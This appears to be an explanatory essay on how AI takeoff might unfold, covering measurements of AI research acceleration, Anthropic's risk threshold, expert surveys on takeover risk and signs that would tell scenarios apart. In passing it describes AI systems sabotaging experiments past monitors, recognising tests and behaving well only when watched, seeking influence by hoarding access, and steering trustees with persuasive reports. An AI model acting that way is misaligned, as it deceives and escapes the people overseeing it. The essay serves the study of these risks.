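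The available tasks also limit what can be measured. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, had warned in April that such a ceiling makes apparent acceleration hard to confirm. A time horizon might also rise sharply without research speeding up. If keeping a project on track for a year takes barely more ability than doing so for a month, a small improvement could increase an AI's measured horizon twelvefold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, cite strong disagreement about this as a reason to look for other ways to forecast when AI will automate coding.

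The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a longer period. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast over the two years to late 2025 as over the two years before, and that the pace changed around April 2024. That was roughly when developers began to train reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. AI did little of the research at the time, so a new training method can be enough to speed up progress sharply without an intelligence explosion.

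In a separate analysis of four measures, Epoch AI found acceleration in three. A jump followed by a steeper trend fitted best, but other curves also fitted. All three measures mainly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to improve. The fourth, a machine-learning test that gives models no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models were introduced.

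Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index in November 2026, five points above the previous best model. A year earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 154. If the two scores are comparable, the gain was about 20 points in a year, compared with an average of about 14 a year since September 2024. One year of faster gains is too little to distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting speedup.

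Of these measurements, Anthropic's internal index comes closest to distinguishing the three patterns, because it includes unreleased models and METR looked for a change of slope. OpenAI's two percentages can't distinguish them, because two points fit any of the patterns and a percentage must level off before it reaches 100.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. The company's remaining promises to delay depend partly on this threshold, which counts as met if the company observes or expects such a speed-up.

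Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a large but less than twofold speed-up from AI. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR later wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

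On 10 November, in papers for its planned share sale, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The statement is therefore mainly a forecast, not separate evidence that today's models have doubled the pace. The forecast deserves some weight because the company knows a great deal that outsiders don't, but a company selling shares also has a legal reason to disclose a risk early.

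The two sides may partly be measuring from different starting points. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, when Epoch's index was already rising almost twice as fast as before, so twice that pace would be well above twice the 2018–2024 pace. However, much of that earlier speedup came from new training methods, and a threshold meant to detect AI that speeds up research shouldn't count those gains.

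### Could one company gain a decisive lead without a jump?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued that a company or state could get too far ahead to be beaten even if AI improved smoothly everywhere, because a lead of a few months is worth more when everything changes faster.

A company that stayed six months ahead of its rivals on the same curve would have a larger productivity advantage if AI progress sped up. If AI's productivity doubles once a year, the company's AI is 1.4 times as productive as theirs. If the doubling time falls to 3.6 months, it is 3.2 times as productive, and at two months it is 8 times.

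Competitors usually catch up by copying the leader. Kokotajlo thought the leader might stay ahead anyway, because it can use everything the others publish or sell while keeping its own discoveries secret. In a later post he pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew empires with small forces and a modest advantage in weapons and experience. Their success also depended on local allies and on epidemics that had weakened their opponents.

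A country with more productive AI doesn't automatically gain control over other countries. Four rivals that pooled their efforts would outproduce a leader with a 3.2-fold advantage, though not one with an 8-fold advantage. A state with nuclear weapons could still threaten a country whose AI was far better. The leader might also fail to keep its AI secret. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the method for training an AI that outperformed human researchers, and perhaps the model itself.

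A lead like this could make a slow takeoff end abruptly. Rivals might watch the gap widen for two years, each expecting to catch up, until the leader could disable their data centres or outbid them for every new chip. Small differences at the start would then determine who won, which gives each competitor a stronger reason to hurry.

### Does a fast takeoff need competition or customers?

The model with r doesn't include competition, so a monopolist could also set off an intelligence explosion. Competition might even slow one down. If five companies divide the world's AI chips equally and keep their discoveries secret, each can run only a fifth as many AI researchers as a single owner could, and they repeat much of one another's work.

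Competition matters more for how soon the feedback begins and how carefully people manage it. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a critique prompted by AI 2027, argues that in 2025 industrial competition was probably the biggest driver of progress, ahead of purely technical factors. Fear of rivals leads a company to buy more chips sooner and hand more of its research to AI. In AI 2027, OpenBrain cites the Chinese project as its reason for continuing to use a model that its own staff distrust, though that project isn't what makes OpenBrain's models improve.

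Customers matter mostly before the software loop starts, because they pay for the chips. Todd describes a cycle in which revenue buys computing power, which produces better models and more revenue. Once a company has enough chips and cash, the software loop could run entirely on internal deployment. If r = 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the company would need money for less than two years.

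Davidson and colleagues also describe slower loops in which AI improves chip design or builds more chip factories. Those would need suppliers, construction workers and a lot of electricity, so outsiders could notice them early, whereas a software loop would be much easier to miss. AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford says that companies run their own AI with roughly 10,000 times the computing power an ordinary user has. Experts at a 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely runaway automation was, but *When AI Builds AI*, the workshop report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, still treats automated AI research as a potential source of major strategic surprise.

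Outsiders who want to know whether a race is crowding out safety work would therefore have to look inside the companies. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

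## How likely do researchers think each outcome is?

Researchers disagree widely, and surveys haven't found a clear favourite among the three accounts. In 2020, specialists rated scenarios similar to each of the three about equally likely. By November 2026, some prominent forecasters thought that AI might surpass the best human experts within a year or two, while others who had seen much the same evidence thought this unlikely before 2029.

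### Which scenario did specialists expect in 2020?

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021) provides the oldest and most direct comparison. Of the 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance contacted in August 2020, 75 (56%) replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios and "other", so their answers don't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

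| Scenario | What happens | Closest account |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Fast takeoff |
| Part II of *What failure looks like* | Several AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically, and people die out or permanently lose all influence | Sudden breakdown |
| Part I of *What failure looks like* | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence | Gradual drift |
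| War | AI worsens a war between people, who cause the catastrophe deliberately | None |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe | None |

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. But few respondents thought the scenarios equally likely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Respondents also weren't confident in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

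Researchers can have strong opinions even when the medians are similar. Suppose three researchers each give 60% to a different one of the first three scenarios and 10% to each of the other two. The median for each scenario is 10%, although every researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the three is right. Something similar happened in the survey, where the median respondent gave the first three scenarios 50% in total.

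The wording probably made gradual drift look less important than respondents thought it was. Part I counted only if neither of the first two scenarios occurred. If a country spent twenty years handing decisions to AI and the systems then escaped human control, the whole case would count as Part II.

The definition of a catastrophe was also very broad. It included futures in which humanity survives but falls far short of its potential because it used AI badly, or too little. A commenter pointed out that it technically covered a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented. The researchers replied that they had intended to include such cases but should have stated this, and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

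Respondents answered the survey more than two years before ChatGPT appeared and more than four years before *Gradual Disempowerment* was published. No AI had yet broken into another company's systems during a test, and nobody had measured how much AI was speeding up AI research. At the time, 69% said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. The evidence from 2026 may have led some of them to raise it again.

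### What did a panel of 272 experts conclude?

A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds. Experts answer anonymously and give their reasons, then see everyone else's and can change their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and sharing reasons can clear up disagreements that arise only because experts read a question differently.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 finished. The survey covered 24 risks over the next five years, and each expert rated only the risks they knew well. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual and once assuming cost-effective efforts to reduce the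 danger.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With cost-effective efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems. It tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. The experts thought reasonable precautions would cut its chance of causing a catastrophe by more than half. But that estimate assumes companies and governments would take those precautions, which competition discourages.

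The study had no single category for loss of control. Misaligned AI is the closest category to a takeover, and it was not among the top five risks for average severity. "Loss of human agency and autonomy", in which people hand key decisions to AI, is the closest to a gradual loss of control. Like the other 23 risks, it had more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions.

A catastrophe in this study could be far smaller than one in the 2020 survey. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, roughly a thousandth of the world's yearly output, would count. The five-year limit also captures sudden harms better than slow ones, because gradual drift could be well under way in 2030 without crossing any of these thresholds. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may also find security disasters easier to picture than gradual social change.

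The panel agreed more about who was vulnerable than about how severe the harm would be. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if, among other conditions, at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median. Experts reached consensus 81% of the time where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". They disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, particularly for risks without historical precedent, such as misalignment. Each expert named three top concerns, and the most common, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists. These results describe agreement after the last round, so they don't measure how much discussion changed the experts' minds.

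### Where do optimists and pessimists part ways?

Researchers disagree mainly about how AI will develop and what it will cause, and less about present facts or values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The models compared thousands of pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk to find the claims at the root of each disagreement. About 40% of these claims were about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts, 19% concerned current or past facts, and 11% concerned values.

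Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled indefinitely, are a good example. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. Their disagreement comes down to three questions:

- **Will AI improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up?** LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves.
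- **Can people recover from a serious failure?** LeCun expects many good AI systems to contain the bad ones. Yampolskiy says an existential failure leaves no second chance.
- **Is history a good guide?** LeCun points out that new technologies have always led to countermeasures. Yampolskiy doesn't think this helps if the first failure is final.

If they settled the first question, they would also resolve four other disagreements. But slow progress mainly reduces worry about a fast takeoff. It doesn't rule out gradual drift, and the second question matters more for sudden breakdown.

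Across the podcast, the most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people. The most common optimistic argument, made by 10 speakers, was that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Some of the optimists' interviews are now years old. Faster progress would weaken this argument more than another they made, that because humans design AI, it lacks the drives that would lead it to harm people.

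These counts cover podcast guests, not researchers in general. They also depend on language models to supply the assumptions that speakers left unstated, although two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of the 200 arguments they checked.

### Why did some forecasters change their minds in 2026?

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, would have said early in 2026 that superintelligence was most of a decade away or longer. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

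Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that proving theorems isn't the same as asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel replied that the difference matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want changes that make training cheaper or models better, whether or not they deepen anyone's understanding. He also cited evidence that AI was already speeding up research, including Anthropic's report that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

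The comparison with mathematics has a weakness, because experiments in AI research often take far more resources than checking a proof. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, recorded in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and at another point gave 10–20% over three years. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The main reason was doubt that, with a fixed supply of chips, better software alone could keep the feedback loop going and perhaps fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil accepts that this could happen but thinks the evidence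 is too weak to expect it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of AI 2027, put the same outcome above 50%. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, and expected that progress would then probably speed up a great deal. He thought current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would soon disappear. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their estimates were not hugely different, and that much more serious planning was needed under either one.

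Paul Christiano, whose 2019 post is the standard source for gradual drift and sudden breakdown, now worries most in the short term about automated AI research. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano*, published on 16 November, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. He thought an AI takeover in that year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". According to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026), he put the risk of takeover near 50% over three years if AI companies took no proactive steps.

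Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that hundreds of new mathematical results and METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic influenced Paul Christiano's view. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. He may have changed his mind more about the timing of the danger than about its nature. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, only further in the future.

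### Why can't we simply compare these numbers?

Estimates can be ambiguous because the outcomes overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control to include both people passively giving up control and AI actively undermining it, so a single estimate for "loss of control" could cover all three accounts. The Delphi study's categories also overlap. For example, a race could lead a company to release a misaligned model that then carries out a cyberattack, and this one disaster would fit at least three categories.

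The estimates are also hard to combine because the risks overlap. The Delphi panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each chance were exactly 10% and the risks were independent, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. If all 18 described the same possible disaster, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel for a combined estimate, and they warn readers not to infer one.

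Samples can also over-represent people who are already worried. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% on a similar question, which the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered beforehand. People who attend such an event are probably more concerned than most, but the higher median may also reflect the question's wording, which specified "unimpeded" AI progress, and more than two years of AI advances since the earlier survey.

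Expert samples are also self-selected. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a commentary on the 2020 survey, reports that in an earlier survey, philosophers of AI and others in speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical researchers put it at around 7%. It adds that people who find the subject silly may not reply. The Delphi panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues note that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do.

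The 2020 figures also assume that a catastrophe has happened. If someone gives the "Superintelligence" scenario 12% on that assumption and thinks a catastrophe has a 5% chance, their overall probability for the scenario is 0.6%. If they thought a catastrophe had a 50% chance, it would be 6%.

A forecast of harm depends on more than what AI will be able to do. Suppose one person gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance and expects people to lose control in half of such cases, while another gives it a 50% chance and expects them to lose control in a fifth. Both put the chance of an explosion in which people lose control at 10%. When Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected this, saying that people would probably lose control to misaligned AI unless companies slowed down substantially.

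Christiano's 10% includes the possibility that developers slow down, but he gave his one in three on the assumption that they don't. Under that assumption, he put the risk of takeover at "significantly more" than 10%. Dividing the 10% by the one in three, which gives about 30%, therefore doesn't give his estimate of how often superintelligence would take over.

Harm from AI could be likely even if an intelligence explosion is not. If Erdil's median is right and full automation comes around 2040, companies and governments will have about 14 years to build less capable AI into their work. That would make a fast takeoff in the next few years less of a worry, but it would leave much more time for gradual drift, and for society to become so dependent on AI that a sudden breakdown is possible.

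## Which observations would tell the three apart?

An observation helps to choose between two accounts only if one of them makes it more likely than the other does. Suppose someone thinks that gradual drift, sudden breakdown or a fast takeoff is under way, and gives each a one-in-three chance. One afternoon, a hospital chain, an airline and a city government all lose their booking systems because the same AI model has failed. The three organisations have nothing else in common. She judges that a shared failure like this had a 50% chance of happening by now under sudden breakdown, 30% under gradual drift and 10% under a fast takeoff. Dividing each figure by their total, 90%, gives her new probabilities:

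| Account | Before | Chance of such a failure | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden breakdown | 33% | 50% | 56% |
| Gradual drift | 33% | 30% | 33% |
| Fast takeoff | 33% | 10% | 11% |

The chances in the middle are invented, and only the ratios between them matter. She would have reached the same result if she had thought such a failure ten times rarer under every account (5%, 3% and 1%). A second shared failure would raise the probability of sudden breakdown to 71%, as long as it had a separate cause. If one faulty update caused both failures, they would count as only one observation.

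The example leaves out the possibility that none of the accounts is true. Ordinary software has also failed across unrelated organisations, as in the CrowdStrike outage, so suppose the chance of such a failure is 30% if AI is an ordinary technology. If she starts with 25% for each of the four possibilities, sudden breakdown rises to 42%, a fast takeoff falls to 8%, and the other two stay at 25%.

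More than one of the three accounts can be true, although percentages that add up to 100 make them look mutually exclusive. Kasirzadeh describes gradual harm leading to sudden harm, with small disruptions weakening society until a modest shock brings it down. A fast takeoff could also begin in a country that had already handed most of its decisions to AI. It is often more useful to ask which mechanism an observation supports than which account is right.

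Real observations usually settle less than the one in the example. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. After eight weeks, the median estimate was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

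Some questions mattered more to one side than the other. For a worried participant who put the chance of a catastrophe at 25%, the answer to a strong question might have a 20% chance of lowering that estimate to about 6% and an 80% chance of raising it to about 30%. The participants were forecasting whether a catastrophe would happen, not which kind, so these figures don't directly apply to telling the three apart. But they are a reason to collect many weak signs instead of waiting for a decisive one.

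### What does each account predict?

| What to observe | Gradual drift | Sudden breakdown | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in capability relative to inputs | Any pace | Any pace, with no jump just before the failure | Faster than chips and staff can explain, with shrinking doubling times |
| Gap between internal and released models | Matters little | Matters little | Large and widening |
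| How widely people use AI when serious harm begins | Widely, in ordinary institutions | Widely, including in critical services | Possibly very little outside one company |
| Size and correlation of failures | Many small failures, mostly unrelated | Small failures, then many systems at once | Few public failures before a very large one |
| What the systems pursue | A score, or whatever their owners ask | Lasting influence, or neither if they only share a flaw | Lasting influence, if the AI is misaligned |
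| People's bargaining power | Falls for years | Can hold up until the failure | Changes little beforehand, except inside AI companies |
| Whether people can reverse decisions | Harder every year | Seems possible until a crisis | Possible until shortly before the end |

### How could researchers measure growth and secrecy?

A fast takeoff requires AI to improve faster than the growth in chips and staff can explain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a prediction to test this against, from a model that rules out an explosion driven by software alone. Because computing power and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in computing power.

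Suppose computing power has been doubling every six months and time horizons every four. If computing power slows to one doubling a year, time horizons should slow to one doubling every eight months. If they keep doubling every four months, something else is sustaining the pace, and AI that does research is an obvious candidate.

Researchers would have to count all the inputs. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration of 2024 came as developers let models use more computing power to answer each question. Researchers who counted only the computing power used in training would mistake some of the effect of this increase for a gain in efficiency.

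The doubling time is also a more reliable measure than the time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's most skilled testers did the hardest tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical expert. This possible bias remains untested.

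Time horizons mostly cover work with answers that someone can check, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR has also begun to test judgement. Newsroom America reports that models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did and designed no AI tests that METR's staff found useful. AI would need good judgement to take over research completely, so these results should improve before a fast takeoff. METR could repeat the same tests every few months.

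*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies could track themselves. One is capital's share of research spending, which rises if a company spends more on computers and less on people. Others include how researchers divide their time and how the company divides its computing power. Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together because none of them tracks automation perfectly. For example, a company might spend more on chips only because chips have become more expensive.

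The models that companies keep internal are the hardest evidence for outsiders to observe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a case that especially worries some researchers, in which AI advances quickly inside laboratories but spreads slowly. The economy would look normal, and outsiders would learn little until a company decided to deploy its internal models.

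Epoch AI already measures a similar gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed by an average of 8 points on its index, or four months. An independent evaluator could score a company's best internal model the same way and publish the result after a delay.

The gap should be reported in months as well as points. Suppose a company releases every model three months after finishing it. Its internal models will be about 4 points ahead of its public ones if the index rises 15 points a year, and about 7 points ahead if it rises 29 points a year, even though the company is no more secretive.

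### How could researchers measure failures and motives?

Researchers could keep a public register of incidents to learn how widely people were using AI when harm began. The register would record where each system was being used, such as in its developer's laboratory, at a single customer or across an industry. Surveys would measure AI use more generally.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses much broader signs. An unprecedented rise in world energy use would suggest extremely fast growth, while an unprecedented fall, or a higher risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19, would suggest instability. These signs would be hard to miss, but they would come late, and gradual drift might produce none of them. A war could also cut energy use even if AI played no part.

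The same register could show whether failures are correlated. Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI system that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, five or more systems will fail on the same day by chance about once every ten months, and ten or more only about once in 36,000 years. Two days with ten or more failures in the same year would almost certainly mean that the failures shared a cause, even if the hospitals had bought their systems from different companies.

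Simulations can reveal shared reactions before a real crisis does. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models made military and foreign-policy decisions for imaginary countries. The models came from several developers and included GPT-4, Claude 2 and a version of Llama 2. All five escalated the conflicts, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. A later study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour. Simulated countries differ greatly from real ones, but the results suggest that buying from several suppliers would not prevent every correlated failure.

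Motives are harder to measure than failures. The same paper gives an example from nuclear arms control. Russia's SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from the outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

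For now, researchers can set up situations in which pursuing a score and gaining influence lead to different behaviour. For example, an agent might get the top score for repairing a database and then come across a password to the payroll system, which it doesn't need. An agent pursuing only the score has no reason to keep the password, but one seeking lasting influence does.

Companies can also test their monitoring by telling an AI to sabotage some experiments and counting how often the monitors notice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) discusses this method, known as oversight red-teaming. If the monitors catch 60% of the planted sabotage and have found six real cases, they have probably missed about four more. That estimate is too low if real sabotage is harder to spot than the planted kind.

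### How could researchers measure people's power to object and turn back?

Labour's share of income is a familiar measure of how much an economy needs workers, but researchers could also track what people achieve when they use their power. They could compare strikes before and after employers automate to see whether strikes of the same size still win the same concessions. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano distinguishes wealth on paper from effective control over resources. To measure that difference, researchers could ask shareholders, ministers or pension trustees to list their last 20 instructions, then check how many were carried out as intended.

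Under a fast takeoff, workers might lose bargaining power first at the AI companies themselves. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had influence partly because their employers still needed them. If AI took over most of the research, companies might find a similar petition much easier to ignore. Capital's share of research spending would therefore help measure the staff's bargaining power as well as the progress of automation.

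Drills are the most direct test of whether people can reverse a decision. Under gradual drift, drills would probably show staff taking longer each year to do the work without AI. In a sudden breakdown, their speed might matter less than whether neighbouring institutions could help, so some drills should involve a whole region.

Differences between countries provide another test. Jedlička expects some countries to change direction, while Christiano expects those that restrict AI severely to fall behind. Suppose two similar countries automate their tax offices and one later brings its officers back. The case for gradual drift becomes weaker if the cost is modest and the officers stay for ten years, but stronger if the country returns to automation after two budgets.

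### Which signs tell us little?

Record benchmark scores seldom separate the three accounts, since AI improves in all of them. In 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%, so a gold medal would favour Yudkowsky's forecast by at least two to one. It would be weaker evidence of a fast takeoff, because AI could also win gold in a slow takeoff that started early.

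By the time of the competition, a medal was not very surprising either. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than any it had solved. Results on problems of intermediate difficulty would have been more informative, but the competition had none.

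Smooth progress also does little to tell the three apart. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, two groups with opposite forecasts compare their views. The AI 2027 group expects continuous progress that speeds up sharply around the time AI automates AI research. The AI as Normal Technology group expects gradual improvement from year to year, as with earlier technologies. Until AI automates AI research, progress should look much the same under both forecasts.

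A modest speed-up in research also does little to distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains that people who expect a slow takeoff think AI will speed up its own development slightly, then modestly, and only later dramatically. People who expect a fast takeoff must also expect a modest speed-up at some point, though perhaps a brief one. The first doubling in pace is therefore less informative than what follows it.

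*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes three tests for whether AI is breaking with the past. One is whether simple trends still predict performance, but a feedback loop in software can follow a predictable curve, so a good forecast doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. The other two tests are more useful here. One is whether AI materially improves its own training without human oversight, and the other is whether chips, energy and data still limit progress.

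Competitive pressure plays a part in all three accounts, so observing a race doesn't help tell them apart. Public unease doesn't either, since people could worry about AI in any of these futures, including one in which it turns out to be harmless. If Jedlička is right that fear of a technology can lead people to block it, unease matters more for its effect on what happens than as evidence of which account is correct.

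A serious accident, such as an AI shutting down a port for a week, would show that a failure can happen but provide little evidence about whether the damage could become permanent.

### What could mislead us?

Prosperity can hide gradual drift. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano points out that appearing prosperous is an easily measured goal, so AI systems may be especially good at achieving it. A pension fund run by an AI system might double in value while its trustees lose control of what it buys. Whenever they ask to sell a holding, the system sends them a persuasive report on why they should keep it. Nobody sees a reason to complain because the fund's statements look excellent.

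Good repairs can also mislead, because they can remove the medium-sized failures that would otherwise warn people. A quiet year is likely if AI is safe, but almost as likely if a sudden breakdown is several years away. Developers could make quiet years more informative by recording each problem before repairing it, including those that did no damage.

Chan and colleagues propose reviewing defects in this way, with figures on how serious each one was and how long it went unnoticed. *Comprehension Audits* notes that such figures lag behind events, since nobody can count a defect before finding it. Anthropic has published several measures of how much AI contributes to its research and how well people can oversee it, but has not said what value of any measure would lead it to limit the AI's work.

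Companies also decide what outsiders see. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report on the company's progress, though METR could disclose the removal and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Full publication might still have left the company's progress unclear, because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals.

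Published figures can be hard to interpret too. In a July note, METR considered the possibility that AI mostly helps people write code that is 5–20% as valuable as their normal code. Suppose an engineer now writes eight times as much code, and each additional line is worth 10% as much as an original line. The total value of the code has risen to only 1.7 times what it was, but the change could easily be described as an eightfold gain in output.

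Models may also recognise tests, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret. Suppose an influence-seeking model misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does, while a well-meaning model never misbehaves. If the influence-seeking model recognises no tests, it has a 0.1% chance of passing ten in a row. If it recognises 90% of them, the chance is 60%. In the second case, a developer who began with even odds between the two kinds of model and saw ten clean results should still think there is a 37% chance that the model is influence-seeking.

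Bad behaviour in a test is more reliable evidence than good behaviour. A model that detects the test and misbehaves anyway has still misbehaved, although it may have treated the situation as a game. Good behaviour is most useful as evidence during ordinary work, where the model has fewer signs that it is being tested.

### What does the record show at the end of 2026?

In this table, "weakly" means that the evidence is perhaps twice as likely under one account as under the others. This is a rough judgement, since nobody has calculated these ratios.

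| What to observe | Record so far | Which account it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in capability relative to inputs | Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and training compute doesn't explain it | Fast takeoff, weakly |
| Gap between internal and released models | Internal models are ahead, but the public can't see whether the gap is widening | Unknown |
| How widely people use AI when serious harm begins | Harm on the scale of these accounts has not begun | Unknown |
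| Size and correlation of failures | Models share many errors, but the best-documented large failures involved older software | Mixed |
| What the systems pursue | Mostly a score in the Hugging Face attack, though some agents gathered access | Mixed |
| People's bargaining power | Companies hire fewer young people for exposed jobs, but total employment has held up | Gradual drift, weakly |
| Whether people can reverse decisions | Some schools turned back early, but there is little evidence from institutions that depend on AI | Unknown |

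**Growth.** METR's finding favours a fast takeoff because the other two accounts would be just as plausible without any acceleration. It also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The surprise supports a fast takeoff only to the extent that people who believed in one had predicted the finding better.

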